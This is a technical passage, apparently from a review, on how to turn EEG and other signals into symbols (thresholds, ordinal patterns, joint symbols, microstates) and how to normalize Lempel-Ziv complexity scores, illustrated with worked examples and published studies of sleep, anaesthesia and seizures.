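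Extra thresholds capture activity away from the median. In the earlier example of a fast wave on top of a slow one, using quartiles keeps the median threshold and adds two more, near +0.7 and −0.7. The fast wave can then affect the symbols about half the time, instead of 13 per cent of the time. Extra thresholds can also reveal some of the harmonics and amplitude modulation that a median threshold misses.

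The smallest and largest samples determine every threshold in an equal-width scheme. Among 2,500 independent Gaussian samples with standard deviation σ, these typically lie near −3.5σ and +3.5σ. Four equal-width bins then put about 92 per cent of the samples in the two middle bins, which limits the entropy rate to 1.40 bits per symbol, compared with the 2 bits possible with four symbols. If a loose electrode adds one sample at 20σ, the lowest bin extends up to about 2.4σ and contains 99 per cent of the samples, and the limit falls to about 0.07 bits per symbol.

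This outlier barely shifts the thresholds of equal-count bins. Like a median threshold, these bins give the same symbols after any distortion that preserves the ranking of the samples, but they mostly encode noise when a signal has rare jumps. They also fail on data with many identical values. If half the samples are equal, no thresholds can divide the data into equal thirds.

### Ordinal patterns

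Bandt and Pompe introduced ordinal patterns in 2002 to calculate permutation entropy, which measures how evenly a signal uses the possible patterns but ignores the order in which they occur. Zozor, Mateos and Lamberti (2013), in *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches*, show the problem using patterns of two samples, which record only whether the signal rises or falls. Random noise and a signal that alternates between two values both rise half the time, so both have the maximum permutation entropy. Zozor and colleagues therefore ran LZ76 on the string of patterns and called the result Lempel-Ziv permutation complexity. The alternating signal has a count of only three words, while the noise has a high count.

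The method's two main settings are the number of samples per pattern (d) and the delay between them. A delay of 1 uses neighbouring samples, while a delay of 20 uses every twentieth sample. *Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness* (2017) applies this kind of complexity to brain recordings, and *Evidence of Chaos in Electroencephalogram Signatures of Human Performance*, a systematic review, describes an index of anaesthetic depth that uses it.

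Ordinal patterns need no amplitude threshold. Zozor and colleagues showed the benefit with the logistic map, a simple equation in which each value is x′ = r·x·(1 − x). As r increases, the series first settles at one value, then alternates between two, then four, and eventually becomes chaotic. An earlier study had binarized the series at 0.5. But until r reaches 3.237, both of the alternating values are above 0.5, so the binary string is constant and doesn't show the alternation. Ordinal patterns of three samples revealed the alternation without requiring knowledge of the two values.

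### Drift, distortion and noise

Slow drift hardly affects ordinal patterns, because it changes neighbouring samples by almost the same amount. Adding a drift of 0.8 per sample to the eight-sample series gives 1, 2.8, 5.6, 8.4, 12.2, 7, 11.8, 9.6. All six patterns stay the same, but recomputing the tertiles changes four of the eight tertile symbols. Over a long recording, the drift can grow far larger than the signal and still hardly affect the patterns, as long as it remains small within each window. An amplifier that compresses large voltages doesn't change the patterns unless it clips those voltages to a single value, which creates ties.

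The drawback of this robustness is that the patterns contain no amplitudes. The samples 1, 2, 4 and the samples 1, 2, 90 both give the pattern 123. In the logistic map, a tiny oscillation that is dying away and a permanent one both produce two alternating patterns. Zozor and colleagues initially missed the first change of regime for this reason. They detected it after introducing a radius of confidence, δ, and treating values that differed by less than 0.001 as equal.

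*Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) lists robustness to noise among the strengths of permutation entropy, but the measure is robust only when the noise is small compared with the differences between the samples in a window. A 1 Hz wave with an amplitude of 50 microvolts, sampled 1,000 times a second, changes by at most 0.31 microvolts from one sample to the next. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 microvolts is 1 per cent of the wave's amplitude, but it reverses the order of about a third of neighbouring samples at the steepest point, and more elsewhere. With a delay of 20 samples, the steepest change is 6.3 microvolts and the noise almost never reverses it. Noise can still scramble the patterns at the peaks, where the wave is nearly flat.

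Ties cause a related problem. *An empirical evaluation of alternative methods of estimation for Permutation Entropy* (2017) points out that the original method assumes continuous data, in which ties have zero probability. For rare ties, Bandt and Pompe suggested ignoring the affected patterns or adding small random numbers, but adding random numbers would turn a constant signal into noise. Zozor and colleagues instead rank the older of two equal samples as the smaller, so a constant signal gives 123 every time and its count is low. However, a flat stretch then gets the same symbol as a steady rise.

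A radius of confidence can create contradictory rankings. With δ = 1, the falling samples 1.6, 0.8, 0 contain two ties, because neighbours differ by only 0.8. The oldest-first rule ranks the first sample below the second and the second below the third, but the first exceeds the third by more than δ and so should rank above it. A program needs another rule for such cases.

*Calculating permutation entropy without permutations* (2020) preserves ties as information, which increases the number of possible symbols for three samples from 6 to 13. The 2017 evaluation describes another approach, which divides each tied pattern among the untied patterns it might have come from. This works for permutation entropy, which needs only frequencies, but LZ76 needs one symbol at each position.

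### The overlap constraint

Successive ordinal patterns share samples, which rules out many successions. *Characterizing stochastic time series with ordinal networks* (Pessa and Ribeiro, 2019) works this out for patterns of three samples. If the first pattern is 123, then x₁ < x₂ < x₃. The next window contains x₂, x₃ and x₄, so its pattern must begin with a rise. Only three of the six patterns do (123, 132 and 231). By the same argument, every other pattern also has three possible successors.

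The entropy rate therefore cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per symbol, although six symbols could carry up to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Even white noise cannot exceed log 3 / log 6 = 0.61 of the six-symbol maximum.

The true limit for white noise is slightly lower, because the three successors are not equally likely. The new sample x₄ is equally likely to fall below x₁, between x₁ and x₂, between x₂ and x₃, or above x₃. The first two cases both give 231, which therefore has a probability of 1/2, while 132 and 123 have 1/4 each. The uncertainty about the next pattern is 1.5 bits, or 0.58 of the naive maximum. *Conditional entropy of ordinal patterns* (Unakafov and Keller, 2014) studies this uncertainty as a measure in its own right. Knowing earlier patterns as well can only reduce the uncertainty.

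Pessa and Ribeiro show that a pattern of d samples has at most d successors, and that in white noise one of them is twice as likely as each of the others. This gives the limits for other pattern lengths:

| Samples per pattern d | Possible patterns | Possible successors | Limit for any signal, log d / log d! | Limit for white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
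| 4 | 24 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

These limits apply to very long strings, and short ones can score higher. A researcher who expects random data to score 1 could mistake 0.58 for evidence of structure in the brain. For a fair reference, it is better to shuffle the original samples and encode them again than to shuffle the finished symbols, which creates sequences that no signal can produce. Windows that don't overlap remove the constraint on which symbols can follow each other, but they produce only a third as many symbols when d is 3.

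Longer patterns describe the shape of the signal in more detail but need more data. *Entropy determination based on the ordinal structure of a dynamical system* (2015) warns that if the patterns are too long for the series, some important ones may never appear. Seven samples can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but ten seconds of EEG at 250 samples per second contains only 2,500 samples.

Zozor and colleagues also tried their method on one EEG channel from a 39-year-old woman during an epileptic seizure, using ordinal patterns of four samples in ten-second windows of 1,024 samples. Complexity rose steeply when the seizure began and fell about ten seconds later, as the signal became more regular. These changes did not appear with equal-width encodings of up to 16 levels, perhaps because a few large voltages widened the bins. Zozor and colleagues present the recording as an illustration, and one recording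 cannot show how often ordinal patterns would do better.

### Joint symbols for many channels

Ordinal patterns and amplitude bins normally describe one channel, whereas a joint symbol describes all channels at one moment. In the two-channel example from the first section, the pairs 00, 10, 11 and 01 become four different letters instead of eight binary symbols. *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2019) uses the word count of such a string to estimate the joint entropy rate of several series.

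Joint symbols have the advantage that channel order doesn't affect the complexity, because renumbering the channels changes the name of each letter but not which letters are equal. However, two moments match only if every channel has the same value at both. If 24 of 25 channels repeat and one does not, LZ76 treats the result as a different letter. In a combined binary string, LZ76 can still copy the parts that repeat.

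The number of possible symbols doubles with each extra channel. In the next table, each channel is an independent series of fair coin tosses, one for each of 2,500 time points, or ten seconds at 250 samples per second.

| Channels m | Possible symbols 2^m | Expected uses of each symbol | Expected pairs of time points with the same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 625 | 781,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 78 | 97,600 |
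| 10 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 3,050 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.00007 | 0.09 |

With 25 channels, the chance that any symbol repeats is only about 9 per cent. Without repeats, LZ76 has nothing to copy, so almost every time point becomes a word and the recording appears maximally complex.

This also hides large differences between states. Suppose one state uses all 2^25 patterns equally often and another uses only 2^15 of them, again independently at each moment. Their entropy rates are 25 and 15 bits per time point. But in 2,500 time points the first gives about 2,500 words and the second about 2,400, a difference of only 4 per cent. Real channels resemble one another and change gradually, so patterns repeat more often, but the number of repeats still depends heavily on the length of the recording.

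Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017), in *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*, applied joint symbols to connections between channels:

1. Filter the channels to a narrow band around a chosen frequency, and use the Hilbert transform to find the phase of each.
2. For each pair of channels, calculate how constant their phase difference φ is within a running one-second window. The index is R = |⟨exp(iφ)⟩|, where the angle brackets mean an average over the window. It is 1 if the difference never changes and near 0 if it varies widely.
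3. Write 1 ("connected") if R reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the average R from artificial comparison signals, ten for each original.
4. Treat the whole set of connections at each moment as one symbol, and count the words.

Twenty channels form 190 pairs, so there are 2^190, or about 1.57 × 10^57, possible symbols. The sleep and coma segments lasted two to four minutes, with at most 625 samples per second, so none had more than 150,000 time points. Because R comes from a one-second window, it changes little between samples, and the string can contain runs of the same symbol, but a run ends when any one of the 190 connections changes.

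Mateos and colleagues found lower complexity during epileptic seizures and in two patients in a coma. During one seizure, complexity at 5 Hz fell only after about 30 seconds, when the seizure spread and the patient lost consciousness. The results for sleep were less consistent. Complexity was lower than in waking mainly at low frequencies, and in REM sleep it was similar to waking or higher.

Mateos and colleagues suggest that complexity stays high in sleep because the brain continues to process information unconsciously. The huge alphabet may also explain the result, because if most patterns are new in both waking and sleep, the word count can't differ much between them. Reporting how many of the observed patterns recur, and how often, would help distinguish the two explanations. Mateos and colleagues did recognize that the score depends on the sampling rate, so they did not pool patients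 with different rates.

Software can add an error in the opposite direction by treating different patterns as identical. A double-precision number holds about 53 binary digits, so this can happen when a program stores 190 connections as one such number. Comparing the columns of zeros and ones directly avoids the problem.

Zozor and colleagues used another way to reduce many channels to one string, ranking the channels by their values at each moment. In simulations with three channels, this distinguished chaotic signals from noise even when the chaotic channels influenced one another only weakly, a case in which joint symbols from a fixed threshold often failed. But m channels have m! possible rankings, or about 3.6 million for ten channels. *On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs* (2021) instead combines ten channels into their first principal component, which carries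 more than 70 per cent of the variance, and applies a median threshold. This needs only two symbols but discards the relations between channels that joint symbols are meant to capture.

### EEG microstates

Microstate analysis reduces the channels to a few spatial patterns. A clustering algorithm groups similar scalp maps and calculates a template for each group. Each moment then gets the label of the most similar template, usually ignoring polarity. With four templates, a recording might begin AAABBDDC. It uses only four symbols, whereas 64 binarized channels would give 2^64 possible joint symbols.

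*EEG microstate complexity for aiding early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* introduced Lempel-Ziv complexity for microstate sequences, partly because, unlike the usual analysis of transitions, it does not assume that each label depends only on the one before. Dropping that assumption may add little in practice. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* compares real sequences with artificial ones that have the same transition probabilities between labels but no memory beyond the previous label.

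The data came from 19 healthy people in waking and three stages of non-REM sleep, in two-minute segments of 30,000 labels each. Complexity fell with deeper sleep, and every pair of states differed significantly except waking and the lightest stage. But the artificial sequences had almost the same complexity as the real ones (p = 0.88 for the difference), so LZ76 measured little more than how often each label persisted or changed to each other label. LZ76 searches the whole string for repeats, but the comparison showed no sign of longer patterns. The templates also came from each sleep stage separately, so label A does not mean exactly the same thing in waking and in deep sleep.

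Much of the drop in complexity during sleep seems to come from labels lasting longer. When the researchers deleted consecutive repeats, so that ACCCAADDBBA became ACADBA, complexity was instead slightly higher in sleep, by about 0.05 to 0.06 bits per label. They advise caution because the waking values were very skewed and the shortened sequences were more prone to bias. These sequences also have little room to vary, because each label must differ from the previous one. Four templates therefore leave three choices and a maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits per label. The waking sequences averaged 1.574.

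Deleting repeats also makes the sequence's length depend on how often the brain changes state, and longer sequences give higher counts. *Resting-state EEG microstates as electrophysiological biomarkers in post-stroke disorder of consciousness* therefore uses only the first N labels of each shortened sequence.

Every moment must have a label, even if no template fits well. In *An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a "null" symbol for poorly matched moments, so that weak matches do not count as real changes of state. They tested it on four datasets, two comparing Alzheimer's disease with healthy ageing and two covering a range of adult ages. In most cases the null symbol strengthened the relation between complexity and diagnosis or age, but the gain was modest and depended on the number of templates.

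### When a finer alphabet stops helping

The argument for finer alphabets is that they keep everything the coarser ones keep. Merging the two lower quartiles and the two upper quartiles restores the median string. A pattern of four samples contains the pattern of its first three, and a joint symbol for 20 channels contains the one for any ten of them. A finer encoding of this kind cannot have a lower entropy rate, and the link between word count and entropy rate holds for any finite alphabet. With endless data, the only cost would be computing time. (The argument does not cover every larger alphabet. Tertiles do not contain the median string, and seven microstates need not be subdivisions of four.)

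With real data, symbols become rare before LZ76 can find repeats. Whole runs of symbols have to recur, which takes far more data than the recurrence of single symbols. In 2,500 independent symbols, all equally likely, the expected numbers are:

| Alphabet size k | A given symbol | A given run of two | A given run of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 625 | 312 |
| 4 | 625 | 156 | 39 |
| 24 | 104 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
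| 256 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

With 256 symbols, each one occurs about ten times, but a given pair almost never occurs. A histogram of the symbols would look adequate even though the string is far too short for LZ76. Zozor and colleagues give the same warning, and note that constant and periodic signals are exceptions because they repeat from the start. Brain signals are more repetitive than independent draws, so somewhat larger alphabets work for them. The usable size depends on the state of the brain, so an alphabet that works in deep sleep may be too large in waking.

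Very fine amplitude bins also record noise. Once the bins are narrower than the noise, halving their width adds about one bit per sample to the entropy rate in every state. Suppose the rates in waking and anaesthesia differ by 0.5 bits. If finer bins raise the waking rate from 2 bits to 8, the difference remains 0.5 bits but shrinks from a quarter of the waking rate to a sixteenth. Estimating the larger rate also takes more data, so the difference becomes harder to detect even though the finer string contains more information.

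## Normalization by length, symbol frequencies and alphabet size

The Lempel-Ziv word count depends on the string's length, the size of its alphabet and how often each symbol occurs, as well as on how repetitive the signal is. Researchers therefore normalize the count by dividing it by a reference count. The reference differs between papers, so two normalized scores can measure different things.

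Some papers divide only by the length. The review *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience* gives the normalized value as c/n, where c is the Lempel-Ziv count and n is the number of symbols. This value falls as a recording gets longer, because c for a random binary string grows roughly as n / log2 n. For an equally random source, c/n is about 0.10 with 1,000 symbols and about 0.06 with 62,500.

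### Four normalizations

**Length normalization** divides c by n / log_k(n), where k is the alphabet size:

c log_k(n) / n

The reference is the count for a very long string of independent, equally likely symbols. The score measures how close the string is to the most unpredictable one its alphabet allows. For very long strings, the score approaches h / log2 k, where h is the entropy rate in bits per symbol and k is the alphabet size.

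**Entropy normalization** also takes account of the fraction of ones, p:

c log2(n) / (n H(p))

This score tends to h / H(p). It measures how unpredictable the order of the symbols is, given the proportion of ones. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* writes PCI in this form. For larger alphabets, the entropy of all the symbol frequencies, −Σ pᵢ log2 pᵢ, replaces H(p).

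**Shuffle normalization** addresses the same question with a reference of the same finite length:

c / c(shuffled symbols)

**Surrogate normalization** compares the recording with an artificial signal that has the same power spectrum (the strength of each frequency) but random phases:

c / c(surrogate)

A score below 1 means that the recording is more repetitive than its power spectrum alone would lead us to expect.

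Length normalization often doesn't change the relative difference between states. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* applies it to 20-second epochs of 5,120 samples, for which the reference is about 416 words. Every epoch has the same length, so the formula multiplies every count by the same number and leaves the relative difference between caffeine and placebo unchanged.

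That study sets the base of the logarithm, k, to the number of different symbols that occur in the signal. With a median threshold, k is 2 whether it is counted from the signal or taken from the encoding, but with larger alphabets the two values can differ. Suppose one state uses all six ordinal patterns of three samples and another uses only five. For the same word count, the second state's score is 11 per cent higher because its k is smaller. It is safer to set k to the number of symbols the encoding allows, which is six in this example.

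### Short strings

The worked string 0001101001000101 (c = 6, n = 16) has a length-normalized score of 1.5, as the first section showed. Entropy normalization divides this score by H(6/16), which is about 0.95, and raises it to 1.57.

Shuffling helps, but a single shuffle is unreliable for a string this short. One shuffle of the 16 symbols, 0100100110000101, has six words, and another, 0010100010011001, has five. The shuffle-normalized score is 1.0 with the first and 1.2 with the second, so short strings require averaging over many shuffles.

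The formula n / log_k(n) is accurate only for extremely long strings. Estevez-Rams and colleagues give Lempel and Ziv's upper bound on the count as

c < n / ((1 − ε) log_k n), with ε = 2 (1 + log_k log_k(kn)) / log_k n

For a binary string of 1,000 symbols, ε is 0.89, so the bound is about nine times the reference count. For 62,500 symbols, the bound is still 2.8 times the reference count. The bound applies only when ε is below 1, so it does not cover the 16-symbol string, or even a string of 10,000 symbols from an alphabet of 27. Actual counts are usually far below the bound, but the bound does not guarantee that a normalized score stays below 1.

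Some strings also have higher counts than random ones. Estevez-Rams and colleagues built such strings by going through all possible words in order of length and adding each one that the parsing would count as new. Their 39-symbol example has 12 words and a length-normalized score of 1.63. Shuffle-normalized scores can therefore exceed 1 too. Schartner and colleagues describe the shuffled score as the upper bound, which is a good approximation for long and repetitive brain recordings but not strictly true of LZ76.

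Estevez-Rams and colleagues propose dividing by the count of one of these maximum strings, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. They tested this on strings of 100,000 symbols with known entropy rates. Their method came closer to the true rate than length normalization did for the logistic map, with errors of at most 4.9 per cent, but was generally further from it for biased coins. For the map, length-normalized scores approached the true rate from above and their scores approached it from below, so two laboratories using different formulas could get different results from the same data even at this length.

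Finite length also inflates the scores of regular strings. The string 0000000011111111 has three words and a length-normalized score of 0.75. A string of 500 zeros followed by 500 ones also has three words, but its score is 0.03. In *Analysis of Biomedical Signals by Lempel-Ziv Complexity*, Hu, Gao and Principe (2006) derived expressions for the word counts of regular and random strings of finite length, and used them to develop a normalization.

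A simple way to use both ends of the scale is to subtract the count of a constant string, which is 2 under LZ76:

(c − 2) / (c(shuffled symbols) − 2)

A constant string would then have a numerator of zero. Its denominator would also be zero if the reference came from shuffling that string, so the reference needs another source, such as random strings with p = 1/2. Subtracting 2 makes almost no difference for recordings with thousands of words.

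### The biased coin

If a coin lands on 1 with probability 0.1 and each toss is independent, the entropy rate is H(0.1), or 0.47 bits per symbol. For long strings, length normalization therefore gives 0.47, while entropy and shuffle normalization both give 1.

| Fraction of ones p | Length-normalized limit, H(p) | Entropy- and shuffle-normalized limit | Factor 1/H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
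| 0.37 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 12.4 |

Now suppose that waking gives independent symbols with p = 0.5 and anaesthesia gives independent symbols with p = 0.1. The length-normalized score falls by more than half. A researcher could report this as a large loss of complexity, even though only the fraction of ones has changed and earlier symbols do not help predict the next one in either state. The change in p may be interesting in itself, but it is easier to interpret if the paper reports p separately.

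Górska and colleagues used entropy normalization and checked it on random strings with different proportions of zeros and ones. All the strings scored 1, as intended. Successive samples of a brain signal are not independent, so a correlated signal is worth checking too.

In a Gaussian signal with a correlation of 0.9 between successive samples, if we threshold at the median, knowing the current symbol leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Raising the threshold until only a tenth of the samples are ones lowers this to 0.28 bits. Dividing by H(p), the entropy of the symbol frequencies, gives 0.59 for the median and 0.61 for the higher threshold. The correction therefore removes nearly all the effect of moving the threshold, at least when we consider only one earlier symbol. It would work less well for a signal whose peaks follow a different pattern from the rest.

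### Nearly silent responses

Dividing by H(p) creates the opposite problem when there are very few ones. At p = 0.02, H(p) is 0.14, so the correction multiplies the score by about 7. In a string of 1,000 symbols, one extra word then raises the score by 0.07, compared with 0.01 at p = 0.5. A few false positives can therefore noticeably change the result.

A high score after entropy or shuffle normalization does not mean that the response is complex. In an extreme case, a string of 1,000 symbols contains a single 1, at position 700. LZ76 divides it into three words: the first zero, the run that ends in the 1, and the remaining zeros. Its length-normalized score is 0.03. But the entropy H(0.001) is only 0.011, so entropy normalization gives 2.6, far above the score of a long series of fair coin tosses. Shuffle normalization gives 1 or 0.75, because moving the single 1 usually leaves three or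 four words.

An entropy-normalized score therefore needs a minimum level of activity, below which researchers do not report it. For PCI, *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* uses a minimum matrix entropy of 0.08, which corresponds to a matrix with about 1 per cent ones.

This floor is close to the entropy expected from false positives alone, since a matrix with exactly 1 per cent of ones has an entropy of 0.081 and just passes. It also allows the correction to multiply a score by up to 12.5. The study had already excluded 3 of 25 participants because their initial response to the pulse was smaller than 10 microvolts from peak to peak in the first 20 trials. A minimum response size is useful because a weak real response and a slightly raised rate of false positives can produce the same p.

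A floor on p, the fraction of 1s, also matters for other sparse encodings. *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes* assigns a 1 where a simulated signal is more than two standard deviations above its mean, then applies the PCI formula. For Gaussian data, p is 0.023 and the correction multiplies the score by 6.4. If each series is standardized by its own standard deviation, shrinking the signal does not change p, so a floor on p would not detect a weak response. The study compared its scores with those of the same model without stimulation, which is a more useful reference.

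### What to shuffle

Shuffle normalization needs no formula for H(p) and automatically uses the right length. Schartner and colleagues chose it over PCI's asymptotic reference because they wanted the same symbols in random order to score exactly 1. They found one shuffle was enough for their strings. They report that the result varied by less than 0.002 per cent of the mean across 50 shuffles of one string. In a string of several thousand words, a difference of one word would exceed that, so the figure may not describe the full range. But even a difference of several words would have little effect on the score.

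With several channels, the score depends on whether the program shuffles the whole combined string or each channel separately. Suppose two channels are independent coins, one with p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.1. The combined string has p = 0.5, so H(p) is 1, but its entropy rate is 0.47 bits per symbol. Shuffling the whole string mixes the channels and gives a reference of 1, so the score is 0.47. This low score comes entirely from the difference in average activity between the channels, although it looks like structure over time.

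Shuffling each channel separately keeps its fraction of ones and gives a score of 1. This makes little difference with a median threshold, because every channel has about the same p. It matters more for PCI, where some cortical sources respond far more than others. PCI uses a single value of p for the whole matrix, which does not correct for these differences, so a response confined to a few sources can score low for this reason alone. That may be desirable in a measure of how widely a response spreads, but it means PCI does not measure only the order of the ones and zeros.

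### Phase-randomized surrogates

Shuffling destroys all relations over time, including the ordinary smoothness of a voltage. Almost every EEG signal scores below its shuffled version for this reason. Surrogate normalization gives a stricter comparison. For one channel, the program does the following:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the voltage.
2. Keep the size of each frequency component but give it a random phase.
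3. Transform back to obtain an artificial voltage series.
4. Calculate the threshold again and turn the series into symbols in the same way as the original.
5. Count the words, and average the counts from many surrogates.

Phase-randomized surrogates must be made from the voltage, before symbolization. The string of zeros and ones has a different spectrum from the voltage, and randomizing its phases would produce intermediate values. A second threshold would turn these back into symbols but change the spectrum again. Comparing the recording with such surrogates would not show whether the recording's own spectrum explains its complexity.

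Randomizing each channel independently also destroys the relations between channels, which was a problem in the propofol study. Adding the same random phases to every channel avoids this by preserving the phase difference between any two channels at each frequency.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe several kinds of surrogate, which preserve different properties:

| Surrogate | What it preserves | Hypothesis it tests |
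|---|---|---|
| Shuffled samples | The sample values | The samples are independent |
| Phase-randomized (FT) | The power spectrum | The signal is linearly correlated noise |
| Amplitude-adjusted (AAFT) | The sample values and, approximately, the spectrum | The signal is such noise after a fixed, reversible distortion |
| Iterated amplitude-adjusted (IAAFT) | The sample values and the spectrum, more accurately | The same as for AAFT |

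A difference from the surrogates does not prove that the signal comes from a nonlinear or chaotic system. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the last three kinds of surrogate on the autoregressive signals described earlier, in 100 simulations of 4,096 samples each. When the random shocks were Gaussian, the complexity of the signals did not differ significantly from that of their surrogates. When the shocks were log-normal, it differed from all three kinds because of the shape of the shocks' distribution, although the signals came from a simple linear equation.

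The threshold also affects which surrogate is suitable. IAAFT surrogates have the same sample values as the original, so median, mean and two-cluster thresholds all keep the same p. Ordinary phase randomization makes the values more Gaussian. If the original is skewed, a mean threshold gives a different p in the surrogate, and the score partly reflects this difference.

The problem is worse for the Hilbert amplitude, which depends on the phases. If a signal has rare bursts, phase randomization spreads their energy over the whole segment. A threshold at the mean amplitude might give p = 0.1 in the original and about 0.46 in the surrogate. The maximum entropy rate is then 0.47 bits for the original and 0.99 for the surrogate, and this difference alone could halve the ratio. Dividing each count by the count for its own shuffled string before comparing the two removes most of this effect.

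Surrogate normalization can considerably change a result. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* compared psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, with placebo in 22 people. When participants had their eyes closed, psilocybin raised the multichannel complexity of spontaneous EEG. Single-channel complexity rose over the back of the head and the middle of the frontal region. After surrogate normalization, only a few scattered channels still showed a significant effect, and it was weaker.

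Psilocybin also reduced theta and alpha power. Changes in multichannel complexity were negatively correlated with changes in alpha power, but the correlation disappeared after surrogate normalization. This suggests that much of the rise in complexity came from weaker rhythms. The rise is still a real effect of the drug, but a power spectrum might have described it just as well. PCI did not change significantly in the same participants.

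### Scores from different alphabets

For a string of 1,000 symbols, the reference n / log_k(n) grows with the alphabet:

| Alphabet size k | Reference count for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 159 |
| 4 | 201 |

If 100 words is about the maximum for a long random binary string, it is only about half the maximum for a four-symbol string of the same length. Dividing each count by its maximum nominally puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but they still measure different things.

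Two example signals, A and B, take only the values −3, −1, 1 and 3. In signal A, the sign alternates and a coin toss decides whether the size is 1 or 3. In signal B, a coin toss decides the sign and the size alternates. The median string records only the sign, while the quartile string records both sign and size.

| Signal | Median threshold (k = 2) | Quartiles (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A: regular sign, random size | 0 | 0.5 |
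| B: random sign, regular size | 1 | 0.5 |

These are the length-normalized scores for very long strings. Entropy and shuffle normalization give the same values because all the symbols are equally common. With a median threshold, B looks completely random and A completely regular, but with quartiles they score the same. No reference count can reconcile these results because the two encodings keep different information.

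The highest attainable score can differ too. Because ordinal patterns overlap, white noise can reach only 0.58 for patterns of three samples, even with endless data. In finite recordings, the bias also grows with alphabet size. In the earlier example with 25 independent channels and 2,500 time points, almost every joint symbol is new, so there are about 2,500 words. Length normalization with k = 2^25 gives 0.45. Entropy normalization with the observed frequencies gives about 1, because the entropy estimated from 2,500 time points cannot exceed 11.3 bits, while the true entropy is 25 bits. The recording is too short for this alphabet, so neither score is very informative about the channels.

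It is therefore better to compare states within one encoding, and to compare encodings by how well they separate the same states.

### Matching the normalization to the scheme

With a median threshold, entropy normalization has almost no effect. Nagarajan and colleagues note this for their own analysis, where the median split sets the entropy of the symbols to 1. Slightly uneven splits also matter little, because the entropy H(p) is at least 0.97 when the proportion p of one symbol is between 0.4 and 0.6. Other schemes can move p much further from 0.5.

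| Scheme | Symbol frequencies | Suitable normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Median of voltage or Hilbert amplitude | p close to 0.5 unless there are many ties | Length, or shuffle for short strings |
| Mean or two-cluster threshold on voltage | p depends on skew and outliers | Entropy or shuffle |
| Mean of Hilbert amplitude | p about 0.46 for Gaussian signals, lower for bursts | Entropy or shuffle |
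| Moving median | p depends on ties and window width | Entropy or shuffle |
| Significance threshold | p can range from 0 to almost 1 | Entropy, with a floor |
| Sparse encoding, such as two standard deviations above the mean | p is often only a few per cent | Entropy or shuffle, with a floor |
| Equal-count bins | Nearly equal | Length with base k, or shuffle |
| Equal-width bins | Often very unequal | Entropy of all symbols, or shuffle |
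| Ordinal patterns | Some successions are impossible | Shuffle the samples, then encode them again |
| Joint symbols | Many symbols may occur only once | Shuffle each channel, and check that symbols recur |

Adding surrogate normalization to any of these schemes helps test whether complexity reveals more than the power spectrum does. It can replace the other normalizations only if p is the same in the recording and its surrogates.

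## Comparisons of schemes on the same recordings

Applying two symbolization schemes to the same recordings is the most direct way to find out how much a result depends on the scheme. A different scheme could reverse a difference between states, change its size, or alter the scores of individual epochs without changing the averages.

### Two thresholds for the voltage

Abásolo and colleagues compared two thresholds, the median and two-cluster splitting. They implanted fine electrodes in the motor area of the frontal cortex of 11 rats, kept them awake for four hours with new objects and sounds, and then left them undisturbed for eight hours. From this undisturbed period they chose clean stretches of waking, NREM sleep and REM sleep, averaging about 8, 12 and 3 minutes per rat, respectively. They cut the recordings into four-second epochs of 1,024 samples and calculated both thresholds separately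 for each epoch.

Complexity was lower in NREM sleep than in waking or REM sleep, and the choice of threshold barely changed the average for each state. Results from different thresholds agreed less well for individual epochs.

| State | Epochs whose two scores differed by more than 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| Waking | 2.7% |
| NREM sleep | 16.8% |
| REM sleep | 1.3% |

For a typical rat, this means about 30 of 177 NREM epochs but only 3 of 119 waking epochs. Such disagreements are easy to miss in an average. If two-cluster splitting gave values 15 per cent lower than the median threshold did in a sixth of the NREM epochs, and the same values in the rest, the NREM average would be only 2.5 per cent lower.

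The NREM epochs with large disagreements also differed from the others in the signal itself. Slow-wave activity here means power between 0.5 and 4 Hz.

| Average in NREM sleep | Scores differ by more than 10% | Scores similar | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-wave activity, % of the overall mean | 121.5 | 95.1 | 0.0007 |
| Signal variance | 81.8 | 58.3 | 0.035 |
| Firing rate, spikes per second | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.046 |

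A likely explanation is that large slow waves make the voltages skewed. The electrodes were in the deep layers of the cortex, where the voltage swings strongly upwards when the neurons fall silent during a slow wave. An epoch with large waves therefore has a long tail of high voltages, which pulls the two-cluster threshold upwards but hardly moves the median. An invented series with one such wave shows the effect:

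4, 9, 1, 7, 3, 15, 26, 30, 25, 14, 8, 2, 10, 5, 0, 6

| Threshold | Value | String | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.5 | 0100011111101000 | 6 |
| Two-cluster | 13.5 | 0000011111000000 | 4 |

The two-cluster string records only the wave, while the median string also records some of the small fluctuations around it. It would be easy to check whether skew is the cause. If it is, two-cluster splitting should usually give the lower complexity score in the epochs where the two schemes disagree, and those epochs should be more skewed than the rest.

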